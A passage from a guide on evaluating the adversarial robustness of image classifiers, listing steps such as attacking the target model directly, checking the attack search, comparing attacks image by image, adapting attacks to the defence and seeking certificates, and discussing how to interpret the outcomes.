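3. **Attack the target model directly.** Use the same images, target classes and budget. Every image on which this attack succeeds and the transferred example failed is a proven case of weak transfer. Without access to the weights, use queries and surrogates with robust training. Any additional successes have the same meaning.
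4. **Check the search if the direct attack also fails.** Add steps and random starts, then raise the budget until the attack succeeds. If success rises with more steps at the original budget, the earlier rate was too low. If the attack fails even without a limit, it is faulty, and its failures at smaller budgets mean nothing.
5. **Compare the attacks image by image.** Averages can hide a problem. Suppose a white-box attack breaks images 1 to 40 and a query attack breaks images 31 to 50. The white-box attack has the higher average, but it missed ten images on which a successful perturbation exists, and together the attacks prove that 50 are vulnerable.
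6. **Adapt the attack to the defence.** Remove or approximate whatever interferes with the gradient, and train surrogates by the defender's own method. If success rises, return to step 3 with the better attack.
7. **Seek a certificate for the images that remain.** Where one is feasible, it settles the matter for that image and budget.

A researcher with white-box access could skip the second step and go to the third, since one competent direct attack can answer most of the question.

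If only a transfer attack is possible and better surrogates don't raise its success rate, the model may be robust or may have weaknesses that none of the surrogates share. If an untargeted white-box attack succeeds but a targeted transfer attack fails, the model is vulnerable, but perhaps not to attacks aimed at the chosen classes. Finding out whether it is requires running the targeted attack on the model itself, as in the evaluation of adversarial logit pairing.

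Robustness is hardest to judge when every attack on a model fails at the perturbation budget of interest, attack success rises smoothly as the budget grows, and neither extra steps nor adapting the attack to the defence changes the results. Both a robust model and one whose remaining weaknesses require an attack that nobody has yet devised would produce these results. Without a robustness certificate, no experiment can rule out the second possibility.
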